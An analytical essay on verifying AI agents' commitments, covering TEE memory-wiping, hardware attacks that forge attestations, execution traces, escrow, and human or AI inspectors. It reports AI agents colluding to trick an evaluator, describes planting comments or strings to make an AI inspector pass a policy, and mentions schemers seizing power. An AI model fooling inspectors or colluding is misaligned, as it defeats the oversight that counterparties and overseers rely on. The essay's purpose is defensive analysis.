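Suppose a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is the same on both days. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day, then raises the price to 0.6 if the customer bought and keeps it at 0.3 otherwise. The customer expects this and buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to it. Over the two days, the shop earns 0.9 from each of the 40 per cent of customers who buy on both days and 0.3 from each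 of the 30 per cent who buy only on the second, for an average of 0.45 per customer. If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns an average of 0.5. It earns more because the customer has no reason to hide its valuation.

Schlegel and Sun also suggest that generals could inspect each other's forces, negotiate and then forget what they saw. In the earlier hidden-army example, Country 1's own agent could do the independent inspector's job if it ran inside a TEE.

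Forgetting can also be a bargaining tactic. Suppose a buyer offers $4,000 for a rug, the seller asks for $10,000, and each waits for the other to give in. Normally, each grows more convinced that the other is stubborn, until one concedes. A buyer that keeps forgetting how long it has waited never becomes convinced enough to concede. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which the seller sees this and accepts $4,000. An agent might therefore have good reason to refuse to negotiate with a counterpart that can prove it forgets.

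A TEE can prove only that it deleted its own copy of the information, so a promise to forget is worth little if the agent's principal has another copy. The other side therefore has to send its secrets directly to the TEE in encrypted form. The TEE must also start with empty memory and have no permanent storage, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues.

### When the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The damage depends on which guarantee an attack breaks. If confidentiality fails, the secrets of the agent's principal are exposed. If attestations can be false, the counterpart may rely on a pass from an inspection that never happened. An attack that changes a program while it runs also undermines the attestation, because the signature is genuine but the program hasn't run as written.

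Some attacks need physical access to the server, but not much money. The equipment costs under $50 for the Battering RAM attack and about $1,000 for WireTap, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cost less than $1,000 and works on newer servers. The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) used $159 worth of parts and needed only one brief visit to the machine.

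Other attacks need only control of the server's software, which a cloud company already has. CISPA, a German research centre, announced one called StackWarp in January 2026. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a later attack by some of the same researchers. *SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, became public in the same week of November as *Mior*. The table also includes TDXRay.

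| Attack | Product | Access | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical | Mainly confidentiality |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Physical | Mainly the integrity of the running program |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX | Physical | Confidentiality and the truth of attestations |
| TEE.fail | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Confidentiality |
| DDRop | Intel TDX | Physical | Confidentiality and the truth of attestations |
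| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | The integrity of the running program |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Software | Confidentiality |
| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Confidentiality and the truth of attestations |
| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Confidentiality and the truth of attestations |
| Skyfall | AMD SEV-SNP | Software | Confidentiality |

The chipmakers mostly fix software attacks and decline to fix physical ones. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for planning no fix for another physical attack. AMD did release patches for StackWarp, a software attack. TDXRay infers private data from how a program uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent the leak, while AMD's *TDXRay* classes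 such leaks as already known and outside its product's scope.

Chuang and colleagues object that the makers expect the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, while many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. None of the attacks in the table targets Nitro Enclaves, but Nitro customers have to trust AWS as both hardware maker and operator.

TEE.fail is especially serious for a counterpart because Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any program, on any processor. The researchers also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. A dishonest seller could buy a server, extract its key and sign a passing result for a policy that no TEE has inspected. The buyer can protect itself by accepting attestations only from particular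 processors in data centres it trusts. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

If the buyer controls the machine, the seller also needs protection from false attestations. A forged attestation could lead the seller to send its policy to a computer with no working TEE. Even a genuine attestation may not be enough. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research showing that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has verified a legitimate one. This is possible because the attestation establishes which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected a system that Meta uses for private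 AI processing in WhatsApp.

Attestations include the firmware version, so a counterpart can reject machines that lack a known fix. But fixes take time to reach machines. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that AMD's first fixes were dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the full firmware update for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. For an earlier firmware flaw, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a November 2025 fix for one series of server processors and an April 2026 fix for the embedded version of that series. Updates also can't protect a policy that someone has already copied.

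Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from different makers. This makes a pass harder to forge but the policy easier to steal, as with committing to a policy under two cryptographic schemes. Dividing the policy among several TEEs, as Stephenson and colleagues propose for inventions, protects secrecy better but complicates the inspection. A simpler precaution is to submit only a short negotiating program, as Nesov proposes. A confidentiality breach would then expose very little, though the counterpart would still need to guard against a forged pass.

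## How does an agent know that the certified policy is the one that acts?

A verdict from a human inspector, a proof or a chip applies to the policy that the principal submitted. Suppose an inspector has certified that the seller's agent will keep its promise to ship within five days of payment. When the buyer later receives an offer in that agent's name, a different policy may have produced it.

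The seller could run a program other than the certified one, and so could the host, the company whose servers run the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) lists what a dishonest host can do: replace the model, alter what it reads, invent or suppress its answers, or collect many answers and pass on only the convenient ones. The paper also cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

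The agent can also change after the inspection without anyone meaning to cheat. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later picks up a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Existing identity systems would still accept its credentials. A tool's code can also change while its name and version number stay the same.

An agent's memory and instructions affect what it does, even when its model and tools stay the same. If the principal adds the line "hold the goods if a better offer arrives", the agent may well break its commitment, even though it still runs the certified network. An inspection that covered every possible input would cover this line, but no inspector can do that for a large language model.

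A certified agent may keep its promise while its principal breaks it through a second agent. Suppose a seller's agent has promised not to pass on the buyer's designs. The seller could still sell them through another agent that nobody inspected, and examining the first agent would not reveal this.

### Can AIs see each other's source code at all?

Writers on AI alignment forums have debated this for years, mostly with very advanced AIs in mind. Optimists say that which program a machine is running is a physical fact, so another AI can learn it from evidence. The inspecting AI could attach instruments to the machine's processor, copy its memory, reconstruct the program and prove things about it. The AI being inspected could help by compressing itself into a program small enough for one processor in a sealed room. Others could decline to deal with an AI that refused.

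Sceptics answer that the evidence passes through equipment the other side controls. A dishonest AI could feed the instruments a false copy of its memory, or load something else after the inspectors leave. A large AI might be spread over many data centres, and inspecting a compressed version in a sealed room shows little about the parts outside it. Questioning the AI doesn't help much either. Two copies of the same model could ask each other for the values of particular weights, but an altered copy could keep an original in a container and use it to answer.

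*Joey Marcellino's Shortform* adds that the "source code" will probably be a neural network, which formal methods may be unable to analyse. One reply questions whether this will still be true of superintelligences that emerge from a long period of AI improving AI.

One proposal uses timing to answer the sceptics' first point. B writes a program that takes 10 seconds on a known chip and at least 20 seconds on the fastest simulation of that chip. The program generates a secret as it runs and uses it to set up an encrypted connection to B. If A's machine completes the connection after 10.5 seconds, the program is running on the real chip, unless A has had special chips made. B then has a program it can trust on one of A's machines, but A may own others.

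I think the optimists' best argument is that the two sides can build a new machine together on neutral ground, where each can watch the construction, and hand their resources over to it. Nobody then has to inspect the original AIs, because they have no resources left to act with. In a simple model, each player sends the text of a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to its machine, which from then on makes that player's moves. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if both players have transferred and defects otherwise. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if one player transfers, the other gets 3 by transferring too and at most 1 by holding back.

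Sceptics object that A could keep some resources back or secretly build a second machine, which would leave the original problem in a new form. The problem does remain, but it is smaller for assets such as registered land or money, because checking that a party has handed them over is much easier than checking what a mind intends. Checking is no easier for things that A can copy or hide, such as software.

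### Why would the loser honour the verdict?

Nesov proposed an arena where simple negotiating programs meet and only the verdict is disclosed, but nothing in the arena makes the losing side comply with the verdict. A principal could send in a negotiator that has no information about the principal's real goals, let it win as many concessions as possible, and defect later.

Defenders of the arena reply that this objection counts against every way of negotiating, since it doesn't matter how the parties reach a result if nobody expects them to respect it. They say the arena addresses other worries, namely that sharing code is dangerous, that agents will lie about themselves and that the principals are too opaque to read. They also argue that capable agents can learn whether a counterpart honours verdicts, and that both sides gain from making this easy because the alternative is a wasteful conflict.

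The first part of this reply seems right to me, but it still requires enforcement from somewhere else. The second part is weaker because a party that plans to cheat also gains from looking reliable, so a shared interest in coordination doesn't make anyone's assurances believable.

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AIs, treats following through as a separate problem. Each side sends a delegate into a sealed "negotiation box", which publishes the conclusion and then wipes the delegates' memories. To get the parties to keep to that conclusion, *Agenda* suggests track records, escrow-like arrangements and giving the other side some leverage, but warns that none of these is enough alone when the stakes are very high.

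A track record deters cheating only if the agent has enough future business to lose. With the same payoffs, an agent that cheats a cooperator gains 2 now but loses 2 in each later encounter if it never gets cooperation again. Honouring the verdict is therefore at least as good as cheating if, after each encounter, there is at least an even chance of another. When one deal is much larger than all the rest, reputation gives little protection.

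### Tying each action to the certified agent

When the whole agent runs inside secure hardware, remote attestation, the chip's signed statement of which code it is running, deals with the substitution of another policy for the certified one. Many agents instead consist of a short program on the host's server that sends prompts to a model run by another company.

Grigor and colleagues designed verifiable execution traces (VET) for these agents. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify the output of each. The agent's identity is a hash of this document, so it stays the same when the agent moves to another server but changes if the principal lists a different model. An inspector could include the hash in its verdict so that a buyer could match later messages to the inspected agent.

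For a model on another company's servers, the verification works like this:

1. The host and an independent notary jointly set up an encrypted connection to the model's provider. Neither can complete it alone, and only the host can read the messages.
2. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript without having seen its contents.
3. The host shows the buyer the relevant parts of the transcript. The buyer checks the notary's signature and compares the request and response with the identity document.

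A direct call to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.8 seconds, and a call with a notary took about 2.5 seconds. By the 32nd message of a conversation it took 6.6 seconds, because each request resends the growing transcript. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that attaches proofs to every decision, at 5.8 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for most negotiations.

The traces show that an answer is genuine, but not that it is the only one, so a host can select or withhold answers. It can also reuse an old proof, because the system doesn't yet check that proofs are fresh. The buyer has to trust the notary and trust the provider to run the model it names.

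Zhou's system checks for changes to the agent using a certificate that covers its model and a hash of its complete set of tools. Whenever the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes the hash and refuses if any tool has changed. For closed-source tools, though, the hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. Zhou leaves memory and conversation out of the hash because they change constantly. A new instruction from the principal can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour without affecting its certificate.

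A verifier can check that the declared model is producing the answers by rerunning it on recorded inputs and comparing the results. If 50 randomly chosen answers all pass, the verifier can be 99 per cent confident that at most about 9 per cent of all answers would fail. If 500 pass, that limit falls to about 0.9 per cent. These checks are useful against routine cheating, but a policy that cheats in only one negotiation out of 1,000, which could be one worth $1 million, would pass 50 checks 95 per cent of the time.

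Replay also requires a model that gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou ran nine models repeatedly with randomness set to zero. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7 per cent of characters on average, but two runs of Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9 per cent, barely more than the 11.4 per cent for two different models. In another test, Zhou retrained three smaller models to add hidden behaviour. Replay detected the altered versions at least 90 per cent of the time in every set-up, because the retraining also changed their ordinary answers. A more careful attacker might avoid changing those answers, a possibility Zhou leaves open.

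*If you can't trust then verify* proposes auditing a data centre by recomputing some of its outputs on a secure machine inside the data centre. The verifier picks the outputs by their hashes, thousands of times a day, so the operator can't steer it towards the honest ones.

Several agents may also contribute to one decision. Suppose the seller's agent promises a delivery date after asking a warehouse agent what is in stock. If nobody can verify the warehouse agent, replaying the seller's agent shows only that it handled the stock report faithfully, and the report may still be false. Zhou proves that one unverifiable agent breaks the verification of everything after it in the chain. The system also prevents a certified agent from giving a helper more permissions than it has, but this restricts only certified helpers.

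Signed records help to establish later what happened. In Zhou's ledger, both parties sign each exchange, and each entry includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter or remove an entry without detection. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, describes three limits of such evidence. The records cover the agent's observable actions but not its reasoning, they reveal later changes without preventing them, and anyone who holds the signing key can produce a valid record of something false. Requiring two signatures makes a false record harder to produce, unless the signers collude.

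Certificates can also expire, which limits how long a buyer might rely on an outdated verdict. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. But signing a new certificate is fast only because it doesn't involve inspecting the policy again. If a changed tool could affect the promise, the inspector has to repeat the examination, and with frequent updates these examinations could become the largest part of the work.

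None of these methods covers the second agent that the principal never registered.

### Binding the outcome instead of the agent

A buyer that can't be sure which policy will act can try to make the question irrelevant. The parties place the assets in escrow, where neither can touch them, and a fixed rule decides who gets what. The rule can run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need this more than people do, because nobody can take an agent to court. (A buyer could still sue the agent's principal, though that may be slow and expensive.)

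*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to every step of a task. In its example, an agent has to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. It may spend at most 2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and disclose information only to the consulate. Like Gopalakrishna's gateway, the system blocks any action that arrives without a valid proof. The contract releases the escrow once the agent proves that it has finished, or refunds it if the deadline passes first.

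A deposit can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in much the same way. Each principal pays a deposit D into a contract that can observe both moves. The contract returns the deposit to an agent that cooperates and keeps it from one that defects. Against a cooperator, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − D by defecting, so a deposit above 2 removes the gain from cheating. With a deposit of 2.5, the payoffs become:

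| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A defects** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. It remains one when agents read each other's code or rely on an inspector's verdict. Neither agent needs to know anything about the other's policy. A smart contract's terms are public, but they contain only this deal, so the seller's pricing rule stays on the seller's machine.

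The contract should take effect only once both deposits have arrived, because a principal that pays alone binds only itself. One-sided promises of money have a similar weakness. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player commits to them separately.

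The contract also needs to know who defected. Suppose it detects a defection with probability d and wrongly penalises a cooperator with probability e. Against a cooperator, honesty then brings 3 − eD and cheating brings 5 − dD, so the deposit has to exceed

2 / (d − e).

With d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the deposit has to exceed 2.5, and false alarms cost an honest agent about 0.25 on average. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 101, the deposit has to exceed 122.5. False alarms would cost an honest agent more than 12 on average, so it would do better to stay out of the deal. The contract could pay forfeited deposits to the other party, which would even out these losses but give each side a reason to fake a breach by the other.

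For most real deals, someone has to judge the outcome. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreement, and the system releases or refunds the fee. The agent's side can also lose collateral for listed failures, such as an unauthorised transfer. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could put up computing time as collateral instead of money.

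Escrow can also be dangerous, because it makes threats believable as well as promises. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own later moves. In one example, the first player commits to an outcome that is catastrophic for both players unless the second accepts a loss of 1. Moving first is never a disadvantage in this model, so agents might race to deploy threats.

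The code can also be wrong. In 2016, attackers used a bug to drain about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Ethereum's users then changed the blockchain to return the money, so even a "binding" contract depends on the people who maintain the system. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, adds that existing commitment mechanisms have privacy and integrity problems, and that users or mediators may manipulate them.

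### Promises that escrow cannot hold

A contract can enforce a promise not to spend money by holding the money or control of the account, but it can't hold an agent's ability to act elsewhere. In the hidden-army example, Country 1 promises not to attack Country 2's weak point, but no contract can lock up Country 1's army.

A deposit may still deter a breach that everyone would see. Country 1 gains only 0.1 by attacking, so a forfeit of more than 0.1 would be enough. Secret breaches are much harder to deter, because the deposit has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose a competitor learns the seller's pricing rule during a deal and promises not to use it. If using it would bring in $50,000 and the chance of detection is 1 per cent, the deposit has to be more than $5 million. The competitor could lower that chance further by using the rule through an agent with no visible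 link to the deal.

Promises not to act also have no natural end. If an agent promises to ship goods, the contract can return its deposit when they arrive. But if it promises never to use a secret, the contract must either hold the deposit indefinitely or return it while the agent can still cheat.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses paying a possibly misaligned AI to help make future AIs safe. Most of the payment would probably stay in escrow until people could judge in hindsight whether the AI had cooperated. The same arrangement could cover a promise not to sabotage something, provided that the AI is patient and that sabotage would eventually be discovered. It would do little to enforce a promise not to seize power, because an AI that succeeded could also take the escrow account.

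## What must an agent trust about the inspector?

An escrow contract needs someone to judge whether the seller kept its promise, and a certificate is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Agents must trust someone or something, but they can specify what they trust it to do. Trusting the inspector involves at least six assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold. In the table, a seller and a buyer each submit a policy for inspection.

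| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The inspector is competent | A policy that breaks its promise only in very large deals gets a pass |
| It reports truthfully | The seller buys a pass for a policy that the inspector knows is bad |
| It keeps the policies secret | The buyer learns the seller's lowest acceptable price |
| It has no stake in the deal | An inspector with ties to a rival supplier fails both sides, and the rival gets the business |
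| It treats both sides alike | It examines the buyer's policy strictly and gives the seller the benefit of the doubt |
| Both sides know all this | The inspector is perfect, but the buyer doubts it and stays out of the deal |

Unequal treatment can go unnoticed in an inspector's overall record. Suppose an inspector never fails an honest agent, but passes 60 per cent of the seller's attempts to cheat and none of the buyer's. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can survive if the inspector passes up to 50 per cent of attempts to cheat, and this inspector's average across the two agents is only 30 per cent. But the seller will still cheat, because it earns 3.4 on average by cheating and 3 by being honest.

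Doubt about the inspector can stop a deal even if the inspector is honest. If the buyer thinks there is a probability q that the seller has bribed the inspector and will cheat, a conditional commitment brings the buyer 3(1 − q) on average. Always defecting brings it 1, so the commitment is worthwhile if q is at most two-thirds. If the payoff for being cheated were −20 instead of 0, the limit would fall to about 9 per cent.

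### Goethe's sealed note

*Goethe's Second-Price Auction* (Moldovanu and Tietzel, 1998) describes a well-documented leak from 1797. The poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered his epic *Hermann and Dorothea* to a publisher named Vieweg. Goethe gave an intermediary, Karl August Böttiger, a sealed note stating his demand, and Vieweg then had to make an offer. If the offer was lower than the demand, Goethe would take back the note unopened and end the negotiation. If it was higher, Vieweg would pay only the amount in the note.

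Vieweg's offer determined whether he got the poem but not what he paid for it, so his best strategy was to offer exactly what it was worth to him. Goethe would then have learned that amount. Authors had few other ways to find out, because publishers concealed print runs and sales. Leaving the note with Böttiger also prevented Goethe from raising his demand after hearing the offer.

Goethe's demand was 1,000 talers. Böttiger wrote to Vieweg as a friend that "you cannot bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or", which was exactly 1,000 talers. Vieweg offered that sum and Goethe accepted. The leak cost Goethe no money, since an honest offer above 1,000 would have brought him the same payment. But he never found out what the poem was worth to Vieweg, who made an estimated 2,600 talers from the first edition alone.

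Canetti and colleagues retell the story to show that assuming a trustworthy mediator is often unrealistic. They call Böttiger Goethe's lawyer, but he was a headmaster in Weimar. In a letter quoted in *Das Epos, das Auktionsgeschichte machte*, Goethe uses Böttiger's title of Oberkonsistorialrat, which belonged to an office in the church administration.

Böttiger held the note as agreed, and the demand inside it was genuine. He failed only to keep the demand secret and to stay neutral. As far as Goethe could tell, an offer of exactly 1,000 talers could have been a coincidence.

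### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study intermediaries who communicate privately with each participant and can break the rules as long as no participant notices. They call a deviation safe if what each participant sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning that it could also have happened under the rules, given some private information the other participants might have. A procedure is credible if no safe deviation leaves the intermediary better off than following the rules.

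In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the top two bids are $100 and $60. The auctioneer can charge the winner $99 by claiming that someone else bid $99, and the winner can't tell. A middleman can cheat in a similar way by quoting the buyer $110 when the seller asks for $96, then keeping the extra $14.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and would notice any overcharge, so the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules undetected. This result assumes that everyone knows what the item is worth to the auctioneer. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) showed that if that value is private, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible. Participants therefore need to know an intermediary's interests as well as its rules.

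An inspector that gives each agent a private verdict on the other can easily lie without being caught. Suppose A and B both submit honest conditional commitments, and the inspector tells each that the other has failed. Both defect, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Each agent sees a failing verdict followed by a defection, just as it would if the other agent had really failed inspection. An inspector that profits from their conflict could do this repeatedly.

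Publishing both verdicts helps, because A would then see a fail on a policy that it knows is honest. But an inspector that admits to a false-fail rate of 10 per cent can call one wrong verdict an ordinary mistake. Five wrong fails in a row are harder to explain, since they would happen by chance with a probability of only 1 in 100,000.

The way an intermediary is paid can also make it more credible. Suppose the host of the arena where two negotiating programs accept or refuse a price fixed in advance earns a fee only if they make a deal. A principal whose program refused would notice if the host falsely announced a deal, and the host would lose its fee if it falsely announced that there was none, so it does best by telling the truth unless someone bribes it. An inspector of policies shouldn't be paid a fee for each pass, because it would gain from false passes, which the counterpart couldn't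 detect until the agent cheated. A flat fee is safer, though it doesn't prevent bribery either.

### A theorem that assumes an honest inspector

Ondras's computer-checked theorem in *Lean-Verified Handshake* (2026) explicitly assumes that the inspector is truthful. The theorem concerns Stag Hunts, games in which mutual cooperation is best for everyone but cooperating alone is risky. For example, suppose two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. An agent should then cooperate only if it thinks its counterpart is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

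Ondras has the agents act through a wrapper, a program to which each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect". Suppose the wrapper makes both agents cooperate if both attest "cooperate", and makes both defect otherwise. Attesting "cooperate" then gives an agent a payoff of 4 or 2, depending on what its counterpart attests, while attesting "defect" always gives 2. An agent never does worse by attesting "cooperate", so it no longer has to estimate what its counterpart will do. Ondras proved this for Stag Hunts with two or more players, including ones with unequal payoffs. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but it is worse for everyone than mutual cooperation.

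The theorem applies only if the attestations are true. This condition is named TrustedOracle in the Lean code, and anyone applying the theorem to a particular inspector must first prove that the inspector meets it. Ondras gives a simple example of an inspector that does and a counterexample that does not. A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, describes automatic checks confirming that all 56 of the project's declarations rely on no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

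However, the theorem can't show that any real inspector is truthful, and Ondras only sketches how secure hardware might supply the attestations. Similarly, *PerMIT* (2026) uses Lean to verify a method of protecting AI agents' memory, but its proofs don't establish that the deployed system matches the mathematical model or that a verifier the system depends on is reliable.

Agents also have relatively little incentive to corrupt the inspector in a Stag Hunt, because an agent that obtained a false attestation and defected against a cooperator would get 3 instead of 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would get 5 instead of 3, so agents would have a reason to corrupt the inspector, though the same wrapper would work if the inspector were truthful.

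### Ways to need less trust

If the inspector is a program, both sides can read its code. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the inspector is the Airlock, a program that checks the agent's proofs. Its code is open, and both parties use remote attestation to check that the running copy matches it, so it doesn't matter who hosts the program. Both parties still have to trust the proof checker, the rest of the software and the descriptions of what the agent's tools do. The framework records who is responsible for each of these assumptions.

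Some promises need judgement as well as proof. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. In the paper's travel example, an agent tries to book its owner's partner hotel, but the expert rates the hotel 5 out of 10 and the contract requires 7. If the agent asks again, it gets the same recorded rating, so it can't keep asking until the hotel passes. However, a mistaken first rating would also stand.

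When one side builds the inspecting machine, the other can check it by taking apart randomly chosen copies. For example, A could build 100 copies, and B could pick one at random to use and take the other 99 apart. If A had tampered with one copy, it would escape detection only if B picked that one to use, a 1 per cent chance. If A had tampered with more than one, B would be certain to take at least one of them apart. One forum proposal for deals between space-faring civilisations repeats a similar choice over many generations of a self-copying machine, halving A's chance of cheating successfully each time. These checks work only if B can recognise tampering, which is hard with modern chips.

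The parties could also use several inspectors. Suppose each of three inspectors passes 10 per cent of cheats and fails 10 per cent of honest agents, and an agent needs passes from at least two. If their errors are independent, a cheat gets through with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

By the same calculation, only 2.8 per cent of honest agents fail, so the panel is better than a single inspector in both respects.

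But inspectors who use the same methods may make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each inspector's false passes come from a weakness that all three share, so 5 per cent of cheats fool all of them. The panel's false-pass rate is then 5.8 per cent. Collusion is worse, as the table shows.

| | False passes if two of three must agree | False passes if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.8% | 0.1% |
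| Half of the errors shared | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| One inspector colludes with the cheat | 19% | 1% |
| Two inspectors collude with the cheat | 100% | 10% |

With one corrupt member, the two-of-three panel is worse than a single honest inspector. Requiring all three to agree protects much better against collusion, but it fails 27 per cent of honest agents even when no inspector is corrupt, and one hostile inspector can block every deal.

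These differences matter most when the temptation to cheat is large. If the payoff for cheating were 51 instead of 5, the highest tolerable false-pass rate would be just under 4 per cent. The two-of-three panel would meet that limit if the inspectors' errors were independent, but not if they were shared. Even this calculation is optimistic, because a cheat that discovered the shared weakness could exploit it every time.

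The parties also have to choose the panel. In many commercial arbitrations, each side names one member and those two choose the third. If A's nominee always passes A and B's nominee always fails it, the third member decides alone, so the panel is no better than one inspector.

Adding inspectors increases the risk that the policy leaks, as does running audits on several makers' hardware. If each of three inspectors has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking the policy, the chance that at least one leaks it is almost 6 per cent.

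Making the inspector forget the policy afterwards reduces this risk, but it would not have helped Goethe, because Böttiger leaked the demand before Vieweg made his offer. The inspector must also be unable to send out anything except the verdict while it works. Nobody can impose that restriction on a human, but it is possible in principle with a machine.

### An AI model as inspector

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and can answer only "yes" or "no". An inspection of an agent's policy could work the same way.

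The proposal has three conditions:

- The model keeps no memory of what it reads.
- Information can enter and leave only by agreed routes, and the parties can verify this as well as the model and the prompt.
- The model is capable of the task and trustworthy.

Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprint, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, let it output only a number from 1 to 10, and wipe its memory by switching it off. The researchers acknowledge that current technology only partly meets the conditions. They also acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will correctly interpret an instruction in ordinary language.

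A model's main attraction is that it can judge things that are hard to define mathematically, such as whether an agent's instructions encourage it to mislead buyers. In a 2025 blog post, *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says another advantage is that each side can test the model in its own laboratory as often as it likes, then delete the working copy after use. Readers replied that auditors can be crooked and that deletion is hard to prove. One suggested that for a simple question, the parties could agree on a short ordinary program instead.

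An experiment by Shumailov and colleagues supports that suggestion. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 random networks were valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. The model accepted only 14 per cent of the valid colourings, and 17 per cent of those it accepted were invalid. It did better at writing a program to check them. Current models are much stronger, but it still makes sense for a model to help write the check rather than perform it, and both parties can read the check before it runs.

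Schneier called the idea mostly science fiction. About 18 months later, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presented a working prototype that runs a language model inside a TEE and answers questions about private documents. A TEE doesn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained the model not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites answers when they paraphrase it. These measures made leakage negligible and lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points. A pass-or-fail verdict leaves much less room for such leaks. The prototype's design doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

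An AI inspector also has to read material written by the party under inspection. A dishonest seller could write in a code comment that the policy has already passed, or search for a string of text that makes the model answer "pass". Removing comments and renaming variables would block the simplest tricks, and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's tests this barely reduced a good model's accuracy. This defence would not work on an agent's standing instructions, because their wording is part of the policy. If the model is public, a cheat can also practise these tricks on a private copy, as with the watchdog, a risk that Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge.

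AI models can be biased, too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Answer quality did not explain the bias, and neither did knowing which model wrote each answer, so hiding the names would not remove it.

The preference can extend to related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that interpret images, judges favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that functioned like themselves. The buyer therefore has reason to object if the seller's agent and the inspector come from the same model family. However, these studies measured opinions about quality, and a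 precisely defined promise leaves less room for favouritism.

A capable inspector might also side with an agent deliberately. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, with some agents ending their own runs to get information for others. A panel of models from different developers would reduce both risks, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses.

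### What each kind of inspector requires

With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent must trust the mathematics and the software, but not a person's character. With a TEE, it must also trust the chip maker and, given the known hardware attacks, whoever has access to the machine. With human inspectors, secrecy depends largely on their discretion and on how well they are supervised, a familiar difficulty in arms control.

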